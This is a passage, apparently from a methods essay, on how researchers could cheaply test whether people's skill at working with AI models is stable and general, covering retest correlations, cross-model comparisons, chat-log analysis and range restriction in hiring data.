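A short study can refute the stability claim but can't confirm it. Suppose 50 people take a reliable test twice, a month apart, and their scores correlate at 0.2. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 0.45, so a true correlation of 0.6 is very unlikely even over one month, and there would be little reason to expect it over a year. If the scores correlated at 0.8, the researchers would still have to wait to find out how long that lasts.

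In one day, researchers could test whether skill carries over between AIs by having about 100 people do several kinds of work with three models. If people's ranks depend heavily on the model, that would already count against a general claim about "skill with AI". Some questions can be studied without new participants, as Riedl and Weidmann did using only public data.

Peh and colleagues suggest rerunning their copying strategies on a newer model to see how fast AI floors change. The rerun requires no human participants. They also suggest asking some people to copy the AI's output, others to edit it lightly and others to work carefully. That would test whether simulated floors predict real people's results.

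Chat logs are another inexpensive source, though those Ikram and colleagues used may cover too short a period to show learning. Researchers who only count messages can also miss important changes. In Ru's example, someone uses the AI as much as before after it makes a serious error, but starts checking its sources. Software that classifies what people do also needs testing. When Fan classified work tasks by their leading verbs, the results agreed only moderately with human judgements (a kappa of 0.49), although two people who read the full descriptions agreed well with each other (0.80).

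An employer that already tests applicants could retest its hires after a year. If it hires only the top fifth of scorers, however, a correlation of 0.6 between the two scores among all applicants would shrink to about 0.33 among those hired. The employer might wrongly conclude that the test had failed, so it should correct for the narrower range of scores or, better, also hire a few people with lower scores.
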